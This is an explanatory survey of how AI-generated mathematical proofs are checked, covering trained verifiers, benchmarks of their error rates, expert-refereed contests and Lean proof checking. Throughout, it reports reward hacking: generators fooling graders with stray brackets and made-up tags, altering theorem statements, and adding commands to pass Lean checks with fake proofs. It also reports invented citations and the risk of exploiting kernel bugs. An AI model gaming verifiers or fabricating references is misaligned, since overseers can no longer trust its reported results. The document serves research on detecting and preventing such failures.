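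In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to judge proofs. They used about 3,000 proofs that people had marked correct or incorrect, and rewarded the model when its verdict matched the human one. They then tested it on 204 competition proofs and on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of these solutions had the wrong answer, so a judge that passed solutions at random would have a precision of 50%.

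The table compares a lenient and a strict set of instructions, before and after training, with a majority vote of five verdicts.

| Measure | Lenient, before | Lenient, after | Strict, before | Strict, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision on competition proofs | 23% | 54% | 58% | 50% |
| Correct competition proofs passed | 100% | 95% | 87% | 96% |
| Precision on numerical problems | 60% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
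| Solutions with the right answer passed | 67% | 17% | 16% | 23% |

With the lenient instructions, training more than doubled the judge's precision on proofs, but only to about the level the strict instructions had reached without training. On the numerical problems, precision barely changed, and more than a third of the solutions the trained judge passed still had the wrong answer. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to recognize the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, more than to follow the mathematics.

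A judge can do fairly well on such data from surface features alone. On the test proofs from the same collection, a rule that checked only for the word "triangle" and a row of three hyphens was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with hyphens. If a judge relied on such features, a generator trained on its scores could increase its reward by changing its punctuation.

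### OpenAI's model declines a problem

OpenAI reported a sign of better self-assessment in July 2025, when its experimental model gave no answer to Problem 6 of the olympiad. Sheryl Hsu, one of three team members on the Sequoia Capital podcast *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, says they spent a lot of computing power on the problem. She says "No answer" was a little disappointing after so much work, but better than an invented solution.

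Her colleague Noam Brown describes a longer test. About a year earlier, before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, a Stanford mathematics professor had emailed him to propose working together on hard problems. With each new reasoning model, the professor asked whether it could solve the same problem, Brown sent him the output, and the professor replied that it was wrong. The olympiad model could not solve it either, but it recognized that it could not. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better at knowing...* treats these emails as an accidental long-term study of self-assessment.

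The study covers one problem. A model that declines two problems it cannot solve might also decline many that it can solve, or bluff on others. Brown says only that the model admits ignorance "at least more frequently".

OpenAI has said little about why the model abstains. The team credits general methods for reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, longer thinking and several agents working in parallel, but not a particular reward for abstaining. The behavior did not carry over to all of OpenAI's later models. GPT-6.2 Astra still guesses on more than half of the factual questions it cannot answer correctly.

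### Proofs that fool the verifier

A generator trained against a fallible verifier gets the same reward for a wrong proof that passes as for a correct one. If it happens to write a wrong proof in a style that the verifier tends to accept, training makes that style more frequent. In this form of reward hacking, the verifier passes more wrong proofs and the average reward rises, but the mathematics gets no better.

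In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small language model graded another model's answers to school mathematics problems during training. The grades soon rose sharply, but true accuracy peaked early. The trained model had learned to add extra brackets and made-up web-page tags, which caused grading errors.

The effect also appears with formal proofs, which Lean can check. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes models that predict whether Lean will accept a proof, for use as a faster source of reward. The best predictor accepted 17.8% of wrong proofs at step 25 of training and 25.7% at step 125. By step 250, two weaker predictors accepted 74.1% and 99.6%. The smaller rise may be partly because the remaining errors were subtler, but that can hardly explain a rate near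 100%.

An and colleagues also saw altered problem statements in their work with prose proofs. They class these as reward hacking too, because a proof of the wrong theorem can still pass the verifier.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a better grader helps. It compared two graders on medical and scientific answers, a weaker one that agreed with a reference panel of models 76–82% of the time and a stronger one that agreed 92% of the time. The reward and the panel's scores rose together under the stronger grader, whereas under the weaker one the reward climbed while the panel's scores levelled off. Even so, the panel rejected 15–28% of the credit the stronger grader newly awarded.

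Developers have several other defences:

- **Retraining the verifier** on the generator's latest proofs, as DeepSeek does. This works for errors that the verifier sometimes catches, but the automatic labels carry over those it always misses.
- **Limiting how far the generator changes.** In the school mathematics experiment, a penalty for drifting from the original model prevented most of the hacking. So did gradient regularization, a penalty on steep slopes in the training objective, which gave better final accuracy.
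- **Giving the grader a marking scheme.** Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a small prover with a scheme for each problem that lists the steps worth points and the claims worth nothing. Its scores on two separate benchmarks rose along with its reward. Nobody can write such a scheme for an open problem without knowing a solution.
- **Paying more for honest answers.** *Honesty Is a Race* tests this with models that either call a program correct, which always pays, or offer an input that breaks it, which pays only if it works. Honesty never collapsed when an honest attempt initially earned more on average than a bluff. But when it earned three times as much, the models called about half of the correct programs faulty.

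*Honesty Is a Race* also proposes giving a large reward at first and reducing it once the model has become better at honest attempts. On a logic task, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest after the reduction, while models trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%.

None of these defences removes errors that every available model shares. NVIDIA's olympiad system accepted a proof only after 16 unanimous verdicts, yet its verifiers' scores implied a total of about 32 points. A separate jury of models also gave about 32, while the official graders gave 30. The verifiers and the jury both gave too much credit on Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. The jury was not part of the contest system, so the generator had not simply learned to exploit one grader.

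A generator can get wrong proofs past a verifier even without being trained against it. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for two hard olympiad problems. All 48 were wrong, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Giving it a correct solution or taking the majority of five verdicts did not fix this.

### A verifier with a guarantee

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) avoid the danger in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* by replacing the trained verifier with an algorithm that people write and prove reliable. A "self-proving" model answers a question and then has to prove to this algorithm that the answer is right. The algorithm may question the model over several rounds, in an exchange called an interactive proof.

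The algorithm must be sound. For every question *x*, every wrong answer *y* and every possible prover,

probability that the verifier accepts *y* ≤ *s*

where *s* is now a small error rate fixed in advance. The bound applies to each question separately, whereas a precision of 99% describes an average over many. It also holds against a prover with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code, so no amount of training can teach a model to break it.

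If the model convinces the verifier on a share β of questions, at least a share β − *s* of its answers are correct. On the remaining 1 − β of questions, the verifier rejects and the user gets no certified answer, so the guarantee does not ensure that the model will succeed.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6, a model gives the numbers 3 and −2. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The equation shows that any number dividing both 30 and 42 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer of 3 would fail because adding or subtracting multiples of 30 and 42 always gives a multiple of 6. No proof of a wrong answer can pass the verifier, so *s* is zero.

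A tiny model trained only to answer was correct on 99.8% of pairs but proved none of its answers. After training on examples of accepted proofs, it proved 60.3% of its answers. Reinforcement learning on the verifier's decisions raised this to 78.3%. Training instead on examples that included intermediate steps of the calculation gave 96.0%. That last model answered 98.6% of the questions correctly, so the verifier rejected a few correct answers along with all the wrong ones, for a precision of 100% and a coverage of 96%.

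The method works only for tasks that have a precise definition of a right answer and an efficient algorithm that has been proved sound. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes its scope as computations that already have interactive proofs. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task.

Nobody has such an algorithm for prose proofs. It would have to interpret ordinary language, fill in the steps that authors leave out and apply the field's unstated conventions. A trained verifier can attempt all this, but we can only estimate its error rate from past proofs, and that rate may change when the generator changes.

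Formal proofs do fit the definition, and Amit and colleagues count models that write proofs in Lean as self-proving. Even there, the guarantee covers only what the checking program checks. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for proofs that passed a Lean-based check, but was allowed to add its own commands and helper definitions. The model learned to use these to pass the check with fake proofs. The developers wrote a program to inspect the structure of each proof, then resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward, which largely stopped the cheating.

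## Testing whether the checker can be trusted

A verifier that reads prose isn't guaranteed to be right, so its developer has to estimate its error rates by running it on proofs that experts have already graded. In a July 2026 test with university-level proofs, every leading model accepted at least a quarter of the wrong ones.

### What a test needs

People who know the subject should grade the test proofs, because a model that grades them may miss the same errors as the verifier. The test also needs many wrong proofs, and their mistakes must be as subtle as those a good generator makes. False statements are an easy source of wrong proofs, because every "proof" of a false statement contains an error, and nobody has to read it to know that the verifier should reject it.

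The tester should also report false acceptances and false rejections separately, because overall accuracy can hide either one. In a hypothetical test with 90 correct proofs and 10 wrong ones, a checker that accepts every proof is 90% accurate but catches none of the wrong ones.

| Verifier | Correct proofs passed, of 90 | Wrong proofs rejected, of 10 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
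|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90 | 0 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Lenient | 88 | 4 | 92% | 69% | 57% |
| Careful | 80 | 9 | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The careful verifier has the lowest accuracy, below even a verifier that never reads the proofs. Yet the careful verifier lets through only one wrong proof, while the lenient one lets through six.

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two shares that balanced accuracy averages, the share of correct proofs passed (*a*) and the share of wrong proofs rejected (*r*):

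balanced F1 = 2 × *a* × *r* / (*a* + *r*)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two shares, so a verifier cannot make up for missing most errors by passing every correct proof. A coin toss scores 50% on both measures. The precision a user would see also depends on the base rate, so neither measure gives it.

### 888 graded proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* includes a test of this kind, called VerifierBench. Its problems come from undergraduate and doctoral exams, textbooks and a Chinese university contest. Several models wrote proofs, and a small model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judged each one several times. The researchers kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied, since those were plausible but hard to judge. Experts with doctoral-level training then graded 888 of them.

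The experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. A grader who stops at the first mistake may record a recoverable error and miss a fatal one later in the proof.

Verifiers in this test must give reasons as well as a verdict. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compares those reasons with the experts' analysis, and its assessments agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B is one of the weakest verifiers in the test, but comparing two reports is much easier than finding the error.

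These are the results for seven of the ten models, each at its highest reasoning effort. The last two columns count a verdict only if the reasons were also right.

| Model | Correct proofs passed | Wrong proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | Wrong proofs rejected for the right reasons | Balanced F1 with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0% | 55.1% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1% | 55.8% | 65.1% |
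| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9% | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% | 50.8% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4% | 39.1% | 55.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0% | 32.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4% | 35.0% | 51.0% |

The other three were Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K2.6 and Intern-S2-Preview-35B. The study's main result is DeepSeek's score of 65.1%, which counts a verdict only if the reasons for it are also right. On verdicts alone, the best score is 76.0%. The verdict is enough to filter out wrong proofs, but revising them also requires the reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected about 18 of every 100 wrong proofs without correctly explaining what was wrong with them.

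Every model was better at passing correct proofs than at rejecting wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 62% of the wrong proofs, so its balanced F1 was only slightly above that of a coin toss. GPT-5.5 was much stricter, often too strict. It rejected 95 correct proofs, 94 of them for reasons such as conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or unimportant choices of notation. It also passed 112 wrong proofs, most of which contained faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument. When GPT-5.5 wrote proofs itself, only two of its 94 failures were due to incomplete arguments or similar structural faults, compared with 25 of the 112 wrong proofs it passed.

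The researchers also compared models' skill at proving and checking on 31 doctoral-level problems. Models that were better at proving tended to reject more wrong proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but also to pass fewer correct ones (−0.49). These effects largely cancel, so skill at proving does little to predict a model's overall score as a verifier.

If only 10% of a generator's proofs were correct, about 25% of the proofs GPT-5.5 accepted would be correct, given its error rates on the test. That figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use, because the test proofs were chosen for being hard to judge. Results from the benchmark's own grader hint at the size of this effect. The researchers trained this grader, a version of Intern-S2-Preview-35B, on expert verdicts, and it accepts a proof only if eight separate runs all pass it. On 94 test proofs not used in its training, it passed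 15% of the wrong ones. But it passed only 2.2% of all GPT-OSS-120B's proofs of doctoral problems, so it must catch obvious failures far more reliably.

Requiring a proof to pass eight runs of the checker instead of one raised the share of wrong proofs rejected from 77% to 85%, while the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the runs had erred independently, only about 19% of the correct proofs would have passed all eight, so the runs evidently make mostly the same mistakes.

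### Judging each step

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests whether a verifier can judge each step of a solution. It uses recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. The solutions come from the strongest models of the time, because their mistakes are the subtlest. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake or relies on an earlier one.

Suppose step 6 of a 20-step proof is false and steps 7 to 15 depend on it. The strict rule counts all ten steps as wrong, so a verifier that flags only step 6 misses nine, even though it has found the error a reviser needs to know about. The rule is more useful to someone who wants to keep part of a failed proof, because it shows which steps do not depend on the error.

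### The same proof, three verdicts

A verifier may also give a different verdict when it checks the same proof again. Naik and colleagues ran each verifier three times on every proof and measured self-consistency, the share of proofs that got the same verdict each time. The smaller open models were up to about 10% less accurate than the leading ones, but up to about 25% less consistent. More reasoning effort made all the models more consistent.

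Most of the smaller models' extra errors were false acceptances. Their average false acceptance rate was 13.3 percentage points higher than the leading models', but the two groups' average false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. The step-by-step instructions that made GPT-5.2 reject too many correct proofs also brought false acceptances close to zero for most models.

The twelve-check method closed much of the gap. One of the three test sets was ProofBench, in which experts graded model-written proofs of 145 competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7 (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025). On this set, the method raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%.

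The earlier two figures also show that simply repeating the check would help little. If the model had a 75.5% chance of being right on every proof, independently each time, three runs would agree on only about 45% of proofs, but they agreed on 76.8%. The model must therefore repeat many of its errors each time it reads the same proof, and a majority vote would not remove those.

### Counting a crash as a verdict

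Software faults can distort a test too. *Viva La Vida* (2026) examines a system in which several models search for a proof and three verifiers from different developers review each attempt. In one case, the prover declared a problem solved with the wrong value, 3/5. The Gemini and GPT verifiers rejected the proof on its merits. The Claude verifier never judged it because its request failed, but the system recorded the error as a rejection, so the verdict looked unanimous.

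Treating a verifier crash as a rejection is a sensible way to avoid releasing unchecked proofs. But in a test, it makes the verifier look better at catching wrong proofs and worse at passing correct ones than it really is. A tester should record crashes separately and rerun those checks.

### First Proof's second batch

In the tests so far, a model judges a proof it is given. In First Proof's second round, experts instead judged what whole systems released when working alone on research problems. *First Proof Second Batch* describes how its four editors collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved, in proofs of at most eight pages, but had not made public. The editors first tried the problems on ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of them. The set is therefore probably harder for AI than a random sample of research lemmas.

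Anna Gilbert, who contributed a problem to the project, describes these trials in *First Proof, Second Proof*. The models could not search the web, and they invented references. The contributors also discussed an impression that the proofs were more likely to be correct without web access, but Gilbert gives no figures.

Between 28 May and 1 June 2026, the editors ran four systems on their own rented servers. Each system had one attempt at the ten problems and 24 hours to finish, with no human help. Thirty mathematicians then refereed the answers, which carried animal names in place of the systems' names. Two or three of them read each answer and gave it one of four grades:

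- **Essentially flawless:** any disagreements are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** the proof has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but repairing the proof would take significant effort.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

If a referee was unsure whether a gap was minor, the editors asked whether a specialist's correction would need another review. If it would, the gap was major. The editors counted the top two grades as passes.

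| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | about $1,014 |

ProofCouncil passed on six problems and submitted nothing for problem 6, because repeated errors from OpenAI's servers used up its time. The editors think it would plausibly have passed on that problem too, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, its main underlying model, did. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best score as "six or seven" and explains that some answers were borderline. Momus also had timeouts or similar faults in at least four of its calls.

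ProofCouncil uses a council of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to vet and improve its answers. It passed two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed and did at least as well on every other problem it answered, but it cost about 27 times as much. The comparison can't show whether the improvement came from better checking or from more attempts at a proof.

Of the 39 answers, 17 passed, a precision of 44%. The rules did not reward a system for withholding an answer. At least five of the 22 failed answers included a statement that they were incomplete, so a filter could have removed them. Others were wrong but written with confidence. Problem 5 asks whether a randomly evolving system has at most one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented its proof as complete, but the proof needs a property to hold everywhere, and the theorem it cites guarantees that property only almost everywhere.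 The editors note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error. On problems 1 and 8, Momus tried to prove the opposite of the true answer.

### References that passed nobody's check

OpenAI instructed ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to give a proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement. On problem 4, the model quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had been asked to prove. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such statement. Given that theorem, the rest of the proof was trivial, and a verifier that checked only the logic would have found nothing wrong.

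The academic teams' systems tried to check citations but still made such mistakes. On problem 8, ProofCouncil supported its main step with one source that covers only a special case and another that is irrelevant. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that models invented facts even when explicitly told to check their references.

Missing citations were also common. Several answers to problem 2 adapted, without credit, a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. One followed his paper line by line in places. These answers still passed because the editors had told referees not to grade a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however poor its citations. A pass in this round therefore means that the mathematics is sound or nearly so, but the citations may still be inadequate.

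### What has been tested since

The rule allowing only publicly available models excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos from the second batch. OpenAI was the only large AI company to enter. In October 2026 the organisers tested five newer systems on ten new problems. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Siege (built on Claude Opus 5.5), MerLean, Humanize and a new version of ProofCouncil (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). Aletheia and Mythos were again absent.

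First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine problems for $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. The organisers said each had solved two more than its counterpart in June. That implies seven for ProofCouncil in June, but the original report listed six passes. Every answer from Humanize, which uses the open model Kimi K3, contained major errors. This time, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and they found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's.

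This round also gave wrong answers negative scores, to encourage systems to abstain. According to First Proof, Siege submitted no answers to some problems. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten, with a precision of 70%.

### When the experts disagree

These tests treat the experts' verdict as the truth, but experts differ about how much detail a proof needs. In the first round, they split five to two on one answer to problem 8. In the second round, the referees debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 or ask for major revisions. They thought the fact missing from the proof was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. One referee placed ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 10 between rejection and major revisions. The UCLA system's answer to problem 7 was correct, but the referees agreed it was too badly written to publish.

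Disagreements over whether a proof should pass affect the pass rate, unlike disagreements about style or between the two failing grades, and they limit how strict a standard a test can confirm. If 2% of the proofs that experts marked as wrong were actually correct, a perfect verifier would pass them, and its measured false acceptance rate would be 2%. A developer could not use that test to show a rate of 0.1%, however many proofs it contained, unless other experts reviewed each disputed verdict.

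The pass mark also matters. Naik and colleagues counted a proof in ProofBench as correct only if it scored 7 out of 7, so a proof that lost one point for a small slip counted as wrong. First Proof would have passed such a proof. A verifier that suits one standard will seem too strict or too lenient under the other.

Results on olympiad proofs may not carry over to research either. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best balanced accuracy in Naik and colleagues' olympiad tests, 87.7%, but its results on the university-level proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* work out to a balanced accuracy of 71.5%. This is partly because the *AdvancedMathBench* proofs were chosen to be hard to judge, but the mathematics is also broader and more advanced. Research proofs also depend on published theorems that the verifier has to find and read.

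Graded research proofs are also scarce, because specialists have to read every one. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's editors, told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". In two days of work, 30 referees found 22 failed proofs. A verifier that rejected all 22 could still have a false acceptance rate of almost 13%.

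## Having a proof assistant check the proof

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof by fixed rules, so nobody has to estimate from graded examples how often it accepts a wrong proof. If Lean accepts a model's proof, the remaining doubts are whether the proof establishes the intended statement, what it assumes, and whether the software works.

### How Lean checks a proof

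overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* introduces Lean with a theorem that 2 equals 2:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The statement is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof follows `by`. Here the proof is only `sorry`, which marks a missing proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning, so an author can write the statement first and prove it later. Replacing `sorry` with `rfl`, the rule that everything equals itself, completes the proof. If the statement were 2 = 3, `rfl` would fail and Lean would report an error at that line.

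Lean translates each statement into a type and each proof into an object of that type. In programming, an object's type is the kind of thing it is. The number 5 has the type "natural number", and a proof that 2 equals 2 has the type "2 = 2". Lean's kernel works out the type of the proof object and accepts the proof if this type matches the statement, which requires no mathematical judgement.

Authors seldom write the proof object themselves. They write commands called tactics, such as `rfl`, which Lean runs to build the object. Tactics can be long, complicated programs with bugs, but the kernel checks whatever they produce. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, describes the kernel as small in the talk *Lean* and points out that users can export a proof and check it with other software.

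Most proofs also rely on earlier results, which Lean takes from a library. The main library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A proof that needs a standard inequality can cite it from Mathlib. If a model cites a theorem it made up, as models often do in prose, Lean can't find it and reports an error.

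A `sorry` deep in a chain of lemmas is easy to overlook in the text, but it leaves a trace in the proof object. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes without proof, so it can detect a `sorry`, as *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains.

Until recently, people translated proofs into Lean or a similar language by hand. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, says its formal proof took about 20 work-years and was about 500,000 lines long. AI can now do the translation, and researchers call this autoformalization. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its models had written in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, about five times as many as Mathlib.

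### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Nobody will read 13 million lines, so a reader needs to know which parts to check. In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if AI wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
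4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a short piece of Lean code meant to state Fermat's Last Theorem. It gives the name `FermatsLastTheorem` to the claim that, for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. Lean still compiles the code because the code only defines the claim and doesn't prove it. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive would correct the claim.

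Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake, since a false statement has no proof. A true statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous. If the code covered only *n* = 4, Lean would accept Fermat's own seventeenth-century proof of that case. The name `FermatsLastTheorem` would make no difference, because Lean does not check whether a name fits the statement.

Many of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 have this kind of gap. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38, or 13%, whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls the corollary impressive in itself. He stresses that OpenAI never claimed the code covered the main theorems, and he suspects the company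 published before some formalizations were complete. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

A more recent example concerns the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the claim that any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is the standard sphere. Six OpenAI papers dated 4 December disprove it, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also state that infinitely many counterexamples exist, and the proof Lean accepted doesn't cover that.

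Reading the statement is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean. Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician with little programming experience, took a Lean course in 2025. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), he estimates that about 10 hours of class time were enough for him to check later that AI had formalized his papers correctly.

The work grows when Mathlib lacks the definitions a statement uses. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, which is unproved, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. These include definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that fit none of the infinite families.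 Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

He considers the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the code defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. This argument rules out only errors that make the statement false. If a faulty entry on the list were broad enough to include many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and Lean would still accept a proof of it.

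### Does the code compile?

Compiling the code makes Lean build every proof object and pass it to the kernel. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He first put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. Then his machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

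A proof that compiles today may not compile next year, because Lean changes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files on its own website, which an AI model writes. Two of the files no longer compiled under the latest release. Both were easy to repair without changing a statement, but only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions specified which version of Lean to use. Applying the first question revealed more faults, since thirteen of the site's descriptions overstated what the files proved.

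### Does the code prove the theorem as stated?

Code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. It may contain a `sorry` or add its own axiom. An author who adds the axiom that 2 = 3, for example, can prove anything in Lean. The code could also redefine a familiar word or symbol so that the statement doesn't mean what a reader would expect.

Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` makes equivalent objects equal in the quotient, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. Running `#print axioms` on a theorem shows whether it uses any other axioms.

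The command runs inside code that the person checking may not trust, so developers have built separate tools. One is Comparator, the tool that confirmed the statement of the unit-distance theorem. Its documentation on Reservoir describes the inputs:

- A **challenge file** contains the theorem's statement, with the proof left out.
- A **solution file** contains the model's proof.
- A **settings file** names the theorems to compare and the axioms allowed. It can also turn on a second kernel.

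Comparator checks the solution against the other two files, so a person only has to read the challenge file and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is.

SafeVerify, an older tool, also compares a proof with a separate copy of its statement. In the blog *Updates*, Axiom developer gasstationmanager recommends keeping all the statements in their own directory and running both tools on them. The developer also runs VibeRegistry, a public list of AI-written formalizations where experts can sign off on the statements.

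A proof can add axioms without cheating. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes Theo, a system that formalizes research papers and enters theorems from earlier papers as axioms, each with its citation. Theo formalized seven papers, two of them without such axioms. For the other five, the certificate shows only that the main theorem follows if the cited results are true and Theo has stated them correctly. Journal referees accept much the same condition, since they seldom recheck the papers that a proof cites.

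### Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel?

All these checks rely on the kernel. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with help from AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel, accepted it, but it was worthless because of a bug in the official kernel. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the official kernel failed to check one part of a rare kind of definition, which made it possible to prove any statement, including false ones.

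Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short example on 28 July, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour. Nobody was likely to trigger the bug by accident, because it required a program that sent a faulty definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally catches such faults. Comparator alone did not protect against the bug, according to the release notes from Lean (2026).

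Nanoda had a different bug instead, which its developer had fixed a week earlier, but the test used the older version. The proof was built to exploit both bugs at once. A third kernel, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its author had copied the design of that part. As with prose verifiers, a second check helps most when its errors are independent of the first check's.

Lawrence Paulson (2026), who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, used the case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* to question the whole practice. He knew of no instance where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. Two days later de Moura gave examples. OpenAI had used an AI trained in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all the mistakes the AI found. A later note from Lean describes a false proof that both the official kernel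 and nanoda accepted, though lean4lean probably would have rejected it. A user is therefore safer with several checkers than with two. Paulson adds that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had such bugs.

Bugs that let Lean's kernel accept a wrong proof used to be rare. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported one during the entire life of Lean 3, the previous version. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, attributes the sudden increase to AI models that are good at finding bugs. He hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless someone told it to. But models have cheated in training by attacking the program around Lean, so a developer who rewards a model for proofs should allow for the possibility that it will exploit a kernel bug.

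Since October, Lean has shipped with four extra kernels, and one command runs them all. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. The consistency proof rules out bugs that would let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement such as 0 = 1. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the kernel and its consistency proof under Breitner's supervision. Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

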